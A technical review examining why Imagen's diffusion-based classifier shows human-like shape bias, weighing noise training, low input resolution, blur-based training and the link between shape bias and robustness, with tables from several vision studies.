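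The split into 36 and 21 points also depends on whether the training noise or the test noise is added first. A complete design would include a standard ResNet-50 tested on noisy images. If its shape bias were already well above 21%, more of the increase would be due to the test noise. If the noise reduced its accuracy to about chance, its shape bias would be hard to interpret.

Imagen also classifies noisy images, so it is reasonable to compare it with the ResNet-50 row that has a shape bias of 78%, as long as the comparison includes that row's accuracy of 0.43. This is still rather unfair to the ResNet-50, which classifies a single noisy copy of each image, while Imagen combines its errors over many noisy copies and gives the lightly noisy ones the most weight. A fairer test would average the ResNet-50's answers over many copies with Imagen's weighting. I would expect its accuracy to recover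 somewhat and its shape bias to fall between 57% and 78%.

Jaini and colleagues also compare the 78% with the 62% that Hermann, Chen and Kornblith reached in 2020 by combining six techniques, mostly changes to training. If the 62% comes from unaltered test images, as it appears to, the comparable figure for training on noisy images is 57%, which does not beat the earlier combination.

### How much of Imagen's lead this accounts for

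Imagen scores higher than a standard ResNet-50 by 78 points on shape bias, 0.15 on OOD accuracy and 0.10 on error consistency. Training the ResNet-50 on noisy images narrows these gaps by 36 points, 0.01 and 0.03 respectively. Adding noise to the test images as well narrows the shape bias gap by 57 points in total, but lowers OOD accuracy and error consistency below those of the standard ResNet-50.

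Jaini and colleagues conclude from the size of the change in shape bias that diffusion-style training is "a crucial factor", though they allow that generative training, data and the language model might also matter. This conclusion is reasonable for shape bias if noise affects a two-billion-parameter denoiser in roughly the way it affects a ResNet-50. The experiment does not support the same conclusion for accuracy. If noise were the main reason for Imagen's accuracy of 0.71, the noise-trained network should have scored clearly higher than 0.57.

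Noise could still matter for accuracy in two ways. The benchmark's average covers 17 very different datasets, so gains on noisy or blurred images may have cancelled losses elsewhere. A ResNet-50 trained on 1.3 million images may also be too small, or have too little data, to handle every noise level without getting worse on clean images. Noise might help a larger model trained on more data, but this experiment can't test that.

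### A replication and more tests

Paul Gavrikov published a noise-trained ResNet-50 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under a name that lists 90 epochs of training. It appears to be one of the 48 ResNet-50s that Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested on ten benchmarks in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*. All 48 have the same architecture and were trained without outside data. On clean test images, the noise-trained network has a shape bias of 51%, against 21% for the standard one, so this second copy reproduces most of the effect of training on noise.

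The replication also makes it unlikely that the 300 epochs caused the original result. In other networks from the study, longer training seems to add only a few points of shape bias. MoCo v3, a method that learns image features without labels, has a shape bias of 30% after 100 epochs, 31% after 300 and 33% after 1,000. With PixMix, a way of altering training images, shape bias rose from 23% after 90 epochs to 26% after 180. Longer training might therefore account for some of the difference between 51% and 57%.

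Gavrikov and Keuper also measured whether noise training makes a network use lower frequencies, which Jaini and colleagues had only inferred. They kept only the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the frequencies in the test images and divided accuracy on these images by accuracy on intact ones. The ratio averages 0.63 for the standard network and 0.79 for the noise-trained one. The noise-trained network is worse on intact images, which inflates its ratio, but multiplying each ratio by the network's accuracy on intact images still shows a modest gain on the filtered images, from 48% to about 53%. On images with only high frequencies, the ratio is 0.01 for both networks, so the standard ResNet-50 had almost no ability to classify such images that noise training could have reduced.

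The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column gives results for MoCo v3 after 100 epochs. Its ordinary ImageNet accuracy is nearly the same as the noise-trained network's, so comparing the two gives a rough check of effective robustness.

| Test images | Standard | Noise-trained | MoCo v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 67.2 | 68.9 |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs, collected the same way) | 63.1 | 54.7 | 56.3 |
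| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 0.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons, toys) | 36.2 | 36.6 | 31.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.1 | 20.0 | 20.5 |
| Stylized ImageNet (photographs repainted in other styles) | 37.1 | 47.1 | 36.8 |
| ImageNet-C (19 corruptions) | 41.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 |
| ImageNet-C̄ (10 further corruptions) | 39.7 | 39.5 | 36.6 |
| Adversarial attack | 18.4 | 48.3 | 24.6 |

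The noise-trained network loses 9 points of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet and almost as many on ImageNetV2, but only 3 on ImageNet with corrected labels. Its gain on ImageNet-A is mostly due to how that dataset was built. The images were chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, and an ordinary ResNet-50 that other researchers trained from scratch already gets 1.9%.

The clearest benefit outside the adversarial test is on Stylized ImageNet, where the texture no longer matches the label and a network that ignores texture should do well. Accuracy on ImageNet-R barely changes, but the noise-trained network is 5 points better there than MoCo v3, so it does well relative to its ordinary accuracy. On sketches it is worse than the standard network and no better than MoCo v3, which is surprising for a network that relies more on shape, because sketches show only shape. A plausible reason is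 that noise hides thin pencil lines as easily as it hides textures such as fur.

This trade-off probably comes from the heaviness of the noise rather than from training on any noise at all. A network trained with NoisyMix, which combines noise with blended images and other alterations, scores 77.1% on ordinary ImageNet and beats the network trained on heavy noise on all ten of the study's benchmarks. Its shape bias is only 32%.

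### Why noise training can hurt on fog and low contrast

The 3.3-point gain on ImageNet-C is an average over 19 corruptions, four of which add random noise. A 16-point improvement on those four, with no change on the rest, would raise the average by about the same amount. Gavrikov and Keuper's table doesn't separate the corruptions, but the network didn't improve on ImageNet-C̄, whose designers picked corruptions that look different from those in ImageNet-C. This suggests that the benefit is fairly narrow.

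Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues gave the standard explanation in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019). Training on noisy images improved accuracy on corruptions that mainly affect high frequencies, such as noise, and reduced it on fog and low contrast. Fog is a smooth haze, so it adds power at low frequencies. A noise-trained network has learned to use those frequencies because a photograph is stronger than white noise there. Fog therefore obscures the part of the image that the network depends on most, and the network makes little use of the fine detail that is still visible.

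Low contrast works differently, because it weakens every frequency by the same factor. The network has learned to discard waves that are too weak to stand out from noise, and more waves are that weak in a faint picture, even one without noise. Cutting the contrast to a quarter cuts the power to a sixteenth. By the formula for the cutoff frequency, a network still tuned to the old amount of noise would then use only a quarter of its former frequency range. The recipe of Jaini and colleagues may soften this effect, since multiplying the image by $\sqrt{a}$ also makes it fainter, but the faint pictures in training are always very noisy as well.

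A year later, however, Rusak, Schott and colleagues found in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) that training with noise of a well-chosen strength made a network more robust to many corruptions it had never trained on. Jaini and colleagues deliberately did not pick a particular strength, so their OOD accuracy of 0.57 is probably not the best that noise training can achieve.

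### From noise to a guarantee

The largest improvement in the table by far is on the adversarial attack. An adversarial attack searches for a tiny change to an image that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. Gavrikov and Keuper used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the classifier's error while keeping every colour value within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of the original. (This $\epsilon$ is unrelated to the noise above.) With $\epsilon$ set to 0.5/255, or half of one brightness step, the noise-trained network classified 48.3% of images correctly, compared with 18.4% for the standard one.

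The usual defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on images that have just been through such an attack. The best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the study reached 66.4% and kept 72.0% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. It beats the noise-trained network on both measures, without any generative modelling.

Noise can do something that adversarial training can't, which is to provide a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed the method, randomized smoothing, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It takes any classifier, runs it on many copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and returns the most frequent answer. If the winning class has probability at least $p_A$ and every other class has at most $p_B$, no change to the image smaller than

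$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and one measures the change by squaring the difference in every colour value, adding up the squares and taking the root. In practice $p_A$ and $p_B$ are estimates from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

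The proof works because, if an attacker shifts the image by much less than $\sigma$, almost any noisy copy of the new image could equally well have come from the old one, so the vote can't change much.

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius $R$ is 0.64. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a change of this size spread evenly across them would alter each by about 0.4 brightness steps. This is close to the limit in Gavrikov and Keuper's attack, but here the protection holds against every possible attack within this radius.

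The method requires only that the classifier usually answers correctly on noisy images. A standard ResNet-50 doesn't, but one trained on noise is correct more often. A prediction from the network that Jaini and colleagues tested with noise amounts to a single vote in this procedure. Another option is to leave the classifier unchanged and remove the noise first. *DiffAug* (Sastry, Dumpala and Oore, 2023) describes a version that uses one denoising step of a diffusion model followed by an ordinary pre-trained classifier with 305 million parameters, and reports that it had achieved the best certified accuracy on ImageNet. That classifier is discriminative and the denoiser is never given a class name, so this result doesn't depend on comparing $p(x \mid y)$ between classes.

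### Diffusion classifiers under attack

Diffusion classifiers have done well against adversarial attacks too. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) reports 75.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 4.77 points better than the best adversarially trained models of the time. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255, which is 16 times the limit in the ImageNet test above, and designed the attacks around the defence. The classifier did not train on any attack, and the study found that it withstood several kinds of attack that a defender had not prepared for better than adversarially trained models did.

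Averaging over many noisy copies should give a diffusion classifier some protection by itself, as in randomized smoothing. The proof for randomized smoothing doesn't carry over automatically, because a diffusion classifier averages errors, which can be any size, instead of counting votes. But *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) cites work from 2024 that combines the two methods and obtains robustness certificates for diffusion classifiers. To measure how much of the robustness comes from modeling $p(x \mid y)$, one would need to compare a diffusion classifier with a smoothed discriminative classifier that uses the same training images and the same noise.

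Huang and colleagues froze a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 without labels and trained a single linear layer to predict the class from its internal activations. Because this is a discriminative classifier built on a denoiser's features, the experiment comes closer to separating the effect of training on noisy images from that of generative classification. The classifier resisted small attacks better than a normally trained network, but it was not competitive with adversarial training. An analysis of the frequencies the attacks exploited showed that the classifier depended less on high frequencies than the normal network did, much like an adversarially trained one.

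Huang and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model's preference for low frequencies is probably due to the noisy images in its training. They contrast it with masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in missing patches of an image, without added noise. Earlier work found that masked autoencoders rely more on middle and high frequencies and end up less robust after adversarial training. The contrast points to noise, rather than to restoring images, as the source of the preference, but it is suggestive at best because the two kinds of model differ in more than noise.

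Robustness figures for classifiers that use randomness can be too high. The PGD attack follows the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the error. If the classifier draws new noise on every run, the gradient changes too, and the attack may fail only because of that. Averaging the gradient over many draws makes the attack stronger. When Huang and colleagues attacked an earlier classifier built on diffusion features this way, its accuracy dropped substantially. They kept the noise fixed in their own experiment to avoid the problem. For similar reasons, RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust classifiers, excludes defences that depend on randomness or on an optimisation loop at test time.

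The 75.67% comes from adaptive attacks, which makes it more credible than a figure from a standard attack. But it is a 2023 result on tiny images with ten classes, and adversarial training has improved considerably since then, largely by adding synthetic training images made with diffusion models. Diffusion classifiers are still so slow on ImageNet that Huang and colleagues consider a full evaluation impractical.

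### Training on denoised images

DiffAug uses a diffusion model to alter the training images of an ordinary classifier. It adds a random amount of noise to a photograph, removes it with a single denoising step, and trains the classifier on the result with the original label. The diffusion model was trained only on ImageNet and doesn't use labels, so the classifier doesn't benefit from web-scale data or a text encoder.

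A single denoising step produces an average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one. After light noise, this average is nearly the original photograph. After heavy noise, it is a smooth blur that may no longer show the right object, and some altered images of dogs look like buildings. Sastry and colleagues argue that the resulting wrong labels don't damage the classifier because the misleading images also look bad, so it can learn to be less confident when image quality is poor. They found that classifiers trained with DiffAug are less certain about images restored from heavier noise, which is consistent with this explanation.

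They also tried denoising the test images. They added noise to copies of each test image at several levels, up to a little under half of the full range, then denoised the copies and averaged the classifier's predictions over them. The table gives accuracy in percent on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, averaged over 15 corruptions. AugMix and DeepAugment are existing methods of altering training images.

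| Classifier | Normal training and test | DiffAug in training only | Denoising at test only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.9 | 20.9 | 27.1 | 32.2 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.1 | 38.6 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 31.9 | 33.8 | 37.1 | 40.4 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix and DeepAugment | 39.5 | 41.2 | 41.9 | 44.8 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 50.8 | 52.8 | 48.3 | 51.9 |

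This is the complete two-by-two design that the noise experiment lacked. For the plain ResNet-50, training on denoised images adds 3 points, denoising at test adds 9, and both together add 14. Most of the benefit therefore comes from processing the test image, which a diffusion classifier always does. An ordinary classifier can gain much robustness to corruption from denoising, without comparing how well different classes explain the image. The denoiser is itself a generative model, though, so the gain still comes from learning what images look like in general, rather than what each class looks like.

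Denoising test images helps better classifiers less. It raises the plain ResNet-50's score by 9 points and the score of the ResNet-50 trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment by about 2, but lowers the vision transformer's by 2.5. Denoising also removes some real detail, and a classifier that already handles corruptions well gains less to make up for that loss. If the same holds for diffusion classifiers, denoising will look more valuable when they are compared with a plain ResNet-50 than with a modern network.

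DiffAug barely lowers accuracy on clean images. The ResNet-50 goes from 76.2% to 76.0%, whereas the network trained on raw noise loses 9 points. This may be partly because DiffAug adds its images to the usual training instead of replacing all of it. But denoising itself also seems to help. Sastry and colleagues trained one classifier on noisy ImageNet pictures and another on the same noisy pictures plus their denoised versions, and tested both at random noise levels. The first got 33.8% right and the second 36.1%. The diffusion model computes the denoised version from the noisy picture alone, so the denoised version contains no extra information about the original photograph. The extra 2.3 points must come from what the diffusion model has learned about images in general, which the first classifier did not learn from labels and noise.

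## Does low input resolution explain the human-like behaviour?

Imagen's classifier works on 64 × 64 pixel images, so a cat with elephant skin loses most of its wrinkles before the model adds any noise. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, argue that Imagen resembles people because of this shrinking rather than because of generative modeling. When they shrank or blurred the test images for a discriminative model, its shape bias came close to Imagen's and its error consistency with humans went higher. Low resolution can therefore produce this behaviour without generative modeling. It explains the shape bias of Stable Diffusion and Parti less convincingly, because they work on much larger images.

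### Shrinking and blurring the test images

Shrinking an image acts as a low-pass filter, removing fine detail and keeping coarse structure. An image 64 pixels wide can't hold spatial frequencies above 32 cycles per image. To remove the same detail from the input to a model that expects 224 pixels, Wolff and colleagues shrank each test image to 64 × 64 and then enlarged it again.

They also tried Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The width of the average, $\sigma$, is in pixels. On an image $N$ pixels wide, the blur multiplies a wave of frequency $f$ by

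$$G(f) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}{N^2}\right)$$

With $\sigma = 2.5$ and $N = 224$, the blur keeps half the strength of a wave of 17 cycles and 8% of the strength of one of 32 cycles. It therefore removes more fine detail than shrinking the image to 64 pixels.

The main test model was OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large vision transformer trained to match about two billion web images to their captions. Wolff and colleagues did not change its weights.

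| | Shape bias | OOD accuracy | Error consistency with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, original images | 60% | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP, shrunk to 64 × 64 | 91% | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred ($\sigma = 2.5$) | 96% | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 95% | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Imagen | 99% | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Average human | 96% | 0.72 | 0.43 |

Shrinking OpenCLIP's input images closes 31 points of its 39-point gap in shape bias with Imagen, and blurring them closes 36. With either change, OpenCLIP also has higher error consistency than Imagen, and with blurring, its gap from the figure for humans is half of Imagen's.

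The blurred OpenCLIP loses little accuracy. It still scores 0.72, the same as people, whereas the noise-trained ResNet-50 fell to 0.43 on noisy test images.

Shape bias alone doesn't show whether OpenCLIP gained shape answers or only lost texture answers. The share of all cue-conflict images that the blurred OpenCLIP classifies by shape would distinguish the two. For the original models, Clark and Jaini reported shares of 84.4% for Imagen, 72.5% for Stable Diffusion and 51.6% for CLIP.

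Prompting also affects the comparison. OpenCLIP averaged over 80 prompts, while Imagen used one. In Jaini and colleagues' tests, CLIP's shape bias was 23 points higher with one prompt than with 80. With a single prompt, OpenCLIP's shape bias might be well above 60% before filtering, which would leave a smaller gap for the filter to explain.

Wolff and colleagues repeated the test on other OpenCLIP models, ResNets, vision transformers and several networks with extra training data. Shape bias rose with stronger filtering in almost all of them, while error consistency usually rose and then fell, so very strong blur can make a model more shape-biased but less like people. The gains were largest for OpenCLIP models that divide the image into patches of 14 pixels rather than 32, possibly because smaller patches make a network more likely to use fine texture.

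A standard ResNet-101, trained only on ImageNet, reached a shape bias of 80% when its test images were blurred with $\sigma = 3.0$. Wolff and colleagues contrast this with the 78% that Jaini and colleagues obtained by retraining a ResNet-50 on noise. They have a fair point that blurring takes less work, since it needs no training. But both figures come from degraded test images, and the comparison covers only shape bias for the ResNet-101, whose accuracy may have fallen similarly.

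### Why higher accuracy can lower error consistency

People get more than a quarter of the benchmark's images wrong. A model that gets nearly everything right can't share many of those errors, so its error consistency has to be low.

Let $p$ be the model's accuracy, $q$ a person's accuracy, and $r$ the share of images that both get right. Cohen's kappa can then be written as

$$\kappa = \frac{2(r - pq)}{p + q - 2pq}$$

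A perfect model has $p = 1$ and $r = q$, so $\kappa$ is zero. If the model is more accurate than the person but not perfect, $\kappa$ is highest when the model is right on every image the person gets right, which means $r = q$. If the person's accuracy is 0.72, the highest possible $\kappa$ is 1 for a model with the same accuracy, 0.84 for a model at 0.78, and 0.24 for a model at 0.95.

Wolff and colleagues calculated this limit for the whole benchmark using the actual human answers. The best possible error consistency is 0.674, and a model can reach it only with an OOD accuracy of 0.67. The limit is higher than the error consistency of 0.43 between two people because each person makes some mistakes that others don't. An ideal model would fail only on the images most people get wrong.

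Blurring may therefore improve OpenCLIP's error consistency just by lowering its accuracy to the human level. If $\kappa$ stayed at the same fraction of its maximum, lowering accuracy from 0.78 to 0.72 would raise $\kappa$ from 0.28 to about 0.33, accounting for more than half of the observed gain. This estimate is rough because the benchmark averages over 46 conditions of very different difficulty.

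Comparison with other models suggests that accuracy isn't the main reason. The CLIP that Jaini and colleagues tested with 80 prompts had an OOD accuracy of 0.71 on unfiltered images but an error consistency of only 0.28. Imagen has the same accuracy and an error consistency of 0.31. The blurred OpenCLIP has nearly the same accuracy but an error consistency of 0.37, so the filter probably shifts its errors towards the images that people find hard.

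### A learned filter and the human eye

Wolff and colleagues also used an optimiser to find the best filter for OpenCLIP. The filter had 12,544 adjustable values that set how much of each frequency got through, and it started by letting almost everything through. For each image, they first worked out whether a model with the best possible error consistency would answer correctly. If so, they adjusted the filter to make the correct answer more likely. Otherwise, they adjusted it towards the wrong answer to which OpenCLIP already assigned the highest probability.

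The result was a low-pass filter with an error consistency of 0.38. The filter was fitted and tested on the same set of fewer than 12,000 images, less than one image per adjustable value. Smoothing the filter and penalising its total strength limited overfitting, but 0.38 is best read as an upper bound.

The penalty also makes the filter's form weaker evidence than it looks that removing high frequencies helps. The penalty favours removing any frequency that doesn't help, and photographs have so little power at high frequencies that removing them would lose little even if they did no harm. The plain blur is better evidence, because it has one adjustable number and scores only 0.01 lower. A high-pass filter gave low error consistency.

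Wolff and colleagues chose $\sigma = 2.5$ because it scored best on the benchmark, so 0.37 is also slightly inflated. The fairest comparison with Imagen's 0.31 is the 0.35 from shrinking, because Imagen's input size determined how strongly shrinking filtered the images.

The proposed reason a low-pass filter would make a network's errors more human is that people in the experiment also received a filtered image. The eye's optics blur the image, and the first stages of visual processing remove more detail. Vision scientists describe the combined effect with the contrast sensitivity function, which gives the faintest striped pattern a person can detect at each spatial frequency. When images are shown briefly, sensitivity shifts towards coarse stripes.

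The benchmark's images appeared for 200 milliseconds and covered three degrees of the visual field. Wolff and colleagues adapted a standard 1979 model of contrast sensitivity to these conditions and found that the Gaussian blur that matched it best had a $\sigma$ of about 2.5 pixels, the same width that gave the highest error consistency. Using the sensitivity curve itself as the filter gave an error consistency of 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from the best blur. This is fairly strong support, because nobody fitted the curve to people's answers on the benchmark.

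It doesn't prove that the human visual system filters photographs this way. The curve describes the faintest visible stripes, and the brain may not weaken clearly visible detail by the same proportion. A better test would show the pictures for longer, because the curve then predicts a different filter that favours intermediate frequencies. Wolff and colleagues did not try this because people given more time move their eyes around the picture and make few errors, many of them from lapses of attention.

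If the explanation is right, Imagen's score is human-like partly by coincidence, because the people saw each image too briefly to use much fine detail and Imagen's input had too few pixels to contain it.

### Does this explain Imagen?

Wolff and colleagues conclude that Imagen's "lower input resolution alone suffices to explain its alignment." Their experiments show that low-pass filtering is sufficient in discriminative models, but they did not run Imagen or any other generative classifier at different resolutions. They have therefore not shown that Imagen would lose its shape bias if it received sharper images.

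Low input resolution can't explain the shape bias of the other two generators, Parti and Stable Diffusion. The benchmark's images are 224 pixels wide, so Jaini and colleagues had to enlarge them for both models. Enlarging adds no information, but it preserves texture. Parti still has a shape bias of 92% and Stable Diffusion 93%, compared with 60% for OpenCLIP on unfiltered images. Noise might explain Stable Diffusion's bias, but not Parti's, because Parti generates images without denoising.

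Error consistency fits the low-resolution explanation much better than shape bias does. All three models share the shape bias, but only Imagen, which has the small input, has unusually high error consistency. Stable Diffusion scores 0.26 and Parti 0.23, both below the 0.28 of an unfiltered OpenCLIP. This pattern suggests that low resolution helps explain Imagen's record for human-like errors, though three models that differ in many other ways can't establish the cause.

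Imagen itself is hard to test at a higher resolution. Its second network works on 256-pixel images, but it also receives the 64-pixel version and relies on it so heavily that the prompt has little effect. Clark and Jaini measured this network's accuracy on ImageNet at only 16.1%.

They did test one generative classifier at several resolutions, though only for ordinary accuracy. Stable Diffusion got 61.9% on ImageNet with full-size images, 34.6% with images shrunk to 64 pixels, and 15.5% at 32 pixels. They suggest this may be because it trained only on high-resolution pictures. CLIP, which trained on some low-resolution images, fell much less, from 75.1% to 63.4% at 64 pixels. That is about the same as Imagen's 62.7%, so CLIP's advantage over Imagen on ordinary photographs is almost entirely due to its larger input.

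The obvious next experiment is to blur the benchmark's images for Stable Diffusion and see whether its error consistency rises as OpenCLIP's did. Blurring might lower Stable Diffusion's accuracy, since it did poorly on small ImageNet images. But the benchmark has only 16 broad categories, and Stable Diffusion was already nearly as accurate as people on most of the benchmark's datasets, one of which contains blurred photographs.

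Low resolution and noise may also be partly redundant, because both remove fine detail. If either is enough to hide the elephant skin, removing the other would change little, and Imagen could keep a high shape bias at 224 pixels because of the noise alone. For the same reason, we can't explain Imagen's shape bias by adding the 31 points from shrinking OpenCLIP's images to the 36 points from training a ResNet-50 on noise.

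Imagen and OpenCLIP both learned from huge collections of captioned web images, so comparing them roughly controls for the amount of data. But OpenCLIP, with two billion training images, may recognise blurred objects unusually well, which may partly explain why the filter works so well on it. The ResNet-101 result shows that filtering can produce a high shape bias without web data, but it doesn't show that filtering also gives an ImageNet model human-level accuracy.

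### Blurring the training images instead

Blurring a test image removes texture, so the result doesn't show whether a network would rely on texture or shape if both were clearly visible. One way to find out is to train the network on blurred images and test it on sharp ones. Researchers tried this well before the work on Imagen's resolution, usually because human vision is often blurry, especially away from the centre of gaze.

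Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight convolutional networks in three ways: on sharp images only, on mostly sharp images with some blurry ones, and on images each given a blur of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels with equal probability. The occasional blur raised shape bias slightly but consistently. The strong blur raised it much more, though not to the human level, and made the networks respond most to lower spatial frequencies. The blur-trained networks were also more accurate on most ImageNet-C corruptions, but their error consistency improved only slightly, and Wolff and colleagues note that it stayed well below 0.2.

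*Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* found less benefit. Training on a mixture of sharp and blurred images made networks about as tolerant of blur as people are, but improved their recognition of global shape only slightly or not at all.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) report the largest effect in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. They trained a ResNet-50 on ecoset, a set of 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories. The images were at first blurry, weakly coloured and without low-contrast detail, roughly as a newborn would see them, and gradually approached adult vision. On sharp test images, shape bias rose from 34% with ordinary training to 90% with the most shape-oriented settings. Milder settings gave 70% and raised ordinary accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%. Intermediate settings gave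 83% but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points.

Lu and colleagues chose these settings after a search that looked at shape bias, a step Jaini and colleagues deliberately avoided in their noise experiment. Still, the result is striking for an ordinary discriminative network trained without web data. Missing texture in the test images can't explain it, because those images were sharp.

Blur turned out to contribute little. Lu and colleagues trained networks with each part of the programme separately and in combination:

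| Training images | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34% |
| Blur only | 41% |
| Blur and weak colours | 44% |
| Reduced contrast sensitivity only | 73% |
| All three | 85% |

The contrast step splits the image into waves and removes those weaker than a threshold, which falls as training continues. Strong waves mostly carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones carry more of its texture. Removing weak waves is more like adding noise than blurring, since noise also hides waves too weak to stand out from it. The result therefore gives some indirect support to the idea that training with noise encourages models to use shape.

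Lu and colleagues gain 7 points by adding only blur to training, while Wolff and colleagues gain 36 by blurring OpenCLIP's test images. The networks and the amounts of blur differ, but a gap is also to be expected because a network that trains on both blurry and sharp images can learn to use texture whenever it is visible, as it is in sharp test images.

Wolff and colleagues suggest another reason why blurring the training images does less for error consistency: a network trained on blurred images classifies them better, so it no longer makes the same errors as people. This is plausible, but it weakens their explanation of Imagen, which was both trained and tested on 64-pixel images. By the same reasoning, Imagen should have adapted to low resolution, which should then have raised its error consistency less than that of OpenCLIP, which was trained mostly on sharper images.

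The missing control is a discriminative classifier trained and tested on 64-pixel images. It might rely on shape because little else remains, or it might learn to use the coarse texture that survives shrinking. Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at that size would take little compute, and its shape bias and error consistency would be better evidence of the effect of Imagen's resolution than filtering the input of a network trained on larger images.

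## Does a higher shape bias mean greater robustness?

A higher shape bias does not reliably mean greater robustness. In Jaini and colleagues' comparison, Parti has a shape bias of 92% and an OOD accuracy of 0.58, while a ViT-L trained on ImageNet-21K has a shape bias of only 42% but an OOD accuracy of 0.73. Other researchers' tests on dozens of networks suggest that relying on shape helps when a picture's texture has changed, as in a painting, but helps much less when noise or another distortion has damaged the picture. The cue-conflict images used to measure shape bias also have flaws that make the score hard to interpret.

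### What the score leaves out

Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the images that a classifier labels by either shape or texture, so it excludes images labelled by neither. A model that labels 100 of 1,200 cue-conflict images by shape and none by texture scores 100%. A model that labels 900 by shape and 200 by texture scores 82%, although it recognises nine times as many shapes. A network's score can therefore rise because it gets worse at recognising textures.

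Imagen did not reach 99% that way, since its answer matches the shape in 84.4% of the images. But even a real preference for shape does not necessarily make a classifier robust. A classifier that can use whichever cue remains should handle both blurred and high-pass images better than one that always relies on shape.

### The original experiment

The claim that shape bias improves robustness comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture was little help in identifying the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs. It also did better on almost every distortion they tried, including noise and changes in contrast, but worse on blurred images.

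This training changes more than shape bias, because the network also sees a much wider range of colours and surfaces. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks that help to separate these effects. One learned from painted and ordinary photographs together. The other, Shape-ResNet, did the same and then trained further on ordinary photographs alone. Shape-ResNet had the highest ImageNet accuracy of the four networks (76.7%, against 76.1% for the ordinary network) and was the best at locating objects in photographs.

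Its shape bias, however, is only 23%, one point above an ordinary ResNet-50's, according to *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The extra training on ordinary photographs removed nearly all the shape bias, yet accuracy on ImageNet and at locating objects went up, so those two gains don't depend on shape bias. More than half of the gain on corrupted photographs disappeared, as the table below shows.

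In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi and colleagues (2021) tested the claim by training networks on images that kept edges and suppressed texture. This raised shape bias without making the networks more robust to corruptions, so a higher shape bias is not enough by itself. In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) object that edges represent shape poorly, for instance when something hides part of the object, and that Mummadi and colleagues tested few kinds of corruption.

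The table compares seven ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet. The accuracies and shape biases come from Gavrikov and Keuper, except the two shape biases for mixed training, which come from Kim and colleagues. The last column divides accuracy on ImageNet-C, the set of corrupted photographs, by accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | Share of accuracy kept |
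|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21 | 76.2 | 41.1 | 54 |
| Painted photographs only | 81 | 60.2 | 39.8 | 66 |
| Painted and ordinary | 37 | 74.6 | 46.9 | 63 |
| Painted and ordinary, then ordinary | 23 | 76.7 | 43.6 | 57 |
| PixMix | 26 | 78.1 | 53.0 | 68 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 52 | 75.8 | 59.5 | 79 |
| Adversarial, strongest attack | 72 | 54.5 | 28.8 | 53 |

In the first four rows, networks with a higher shape bias keep a larger share of their accuracy on corrupted images, which supports the original claim. But the network with the highest shape bias still gets fewer corrupted images right than the ordinary one, because its accuracy on clean images is much lower. The other rows don't fit the pattern. PixMix has a third of the painted-only network's shape bias but keeps a larger share of its accuracy, and the adversarially trained network keeps the smallest share of all despite a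 shape bias of 72%.

### Tests across many networks

Gavrikov and Keuper looked for the link in all 48 of their ResNet-50s using rank correlations, which measure how similarly two scores rank the networks. The networks share an architecture and a training set, so differences in either can't create a false correlation. Across all 48, higher shape bias correlated strongly with lower ordinary accuracy. Among networks without adversarial training, shape bias had no significant correlation with accuracy on corrupted and difficult photographs, but a moderate one with accuracy on a group of sketches, artistic renditions and stylised photographs. Among adversarially trained networks, results on that group and under attack peaked at a shape bias of around 50%.

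They also found a rank correlation of 0.66 between a model's shape bias and the share of its accuracy that it keeps on low-pass images. There were clear exceptions, such as the painted-only network, which has a shape bias of 81% but keeps only 56% of its accuracy on these images, compared with the ordinary network's 63%. So Imagen's high shape bias alone is not evidence that it depends on low frequencies, which the noise and resolution explanations require.

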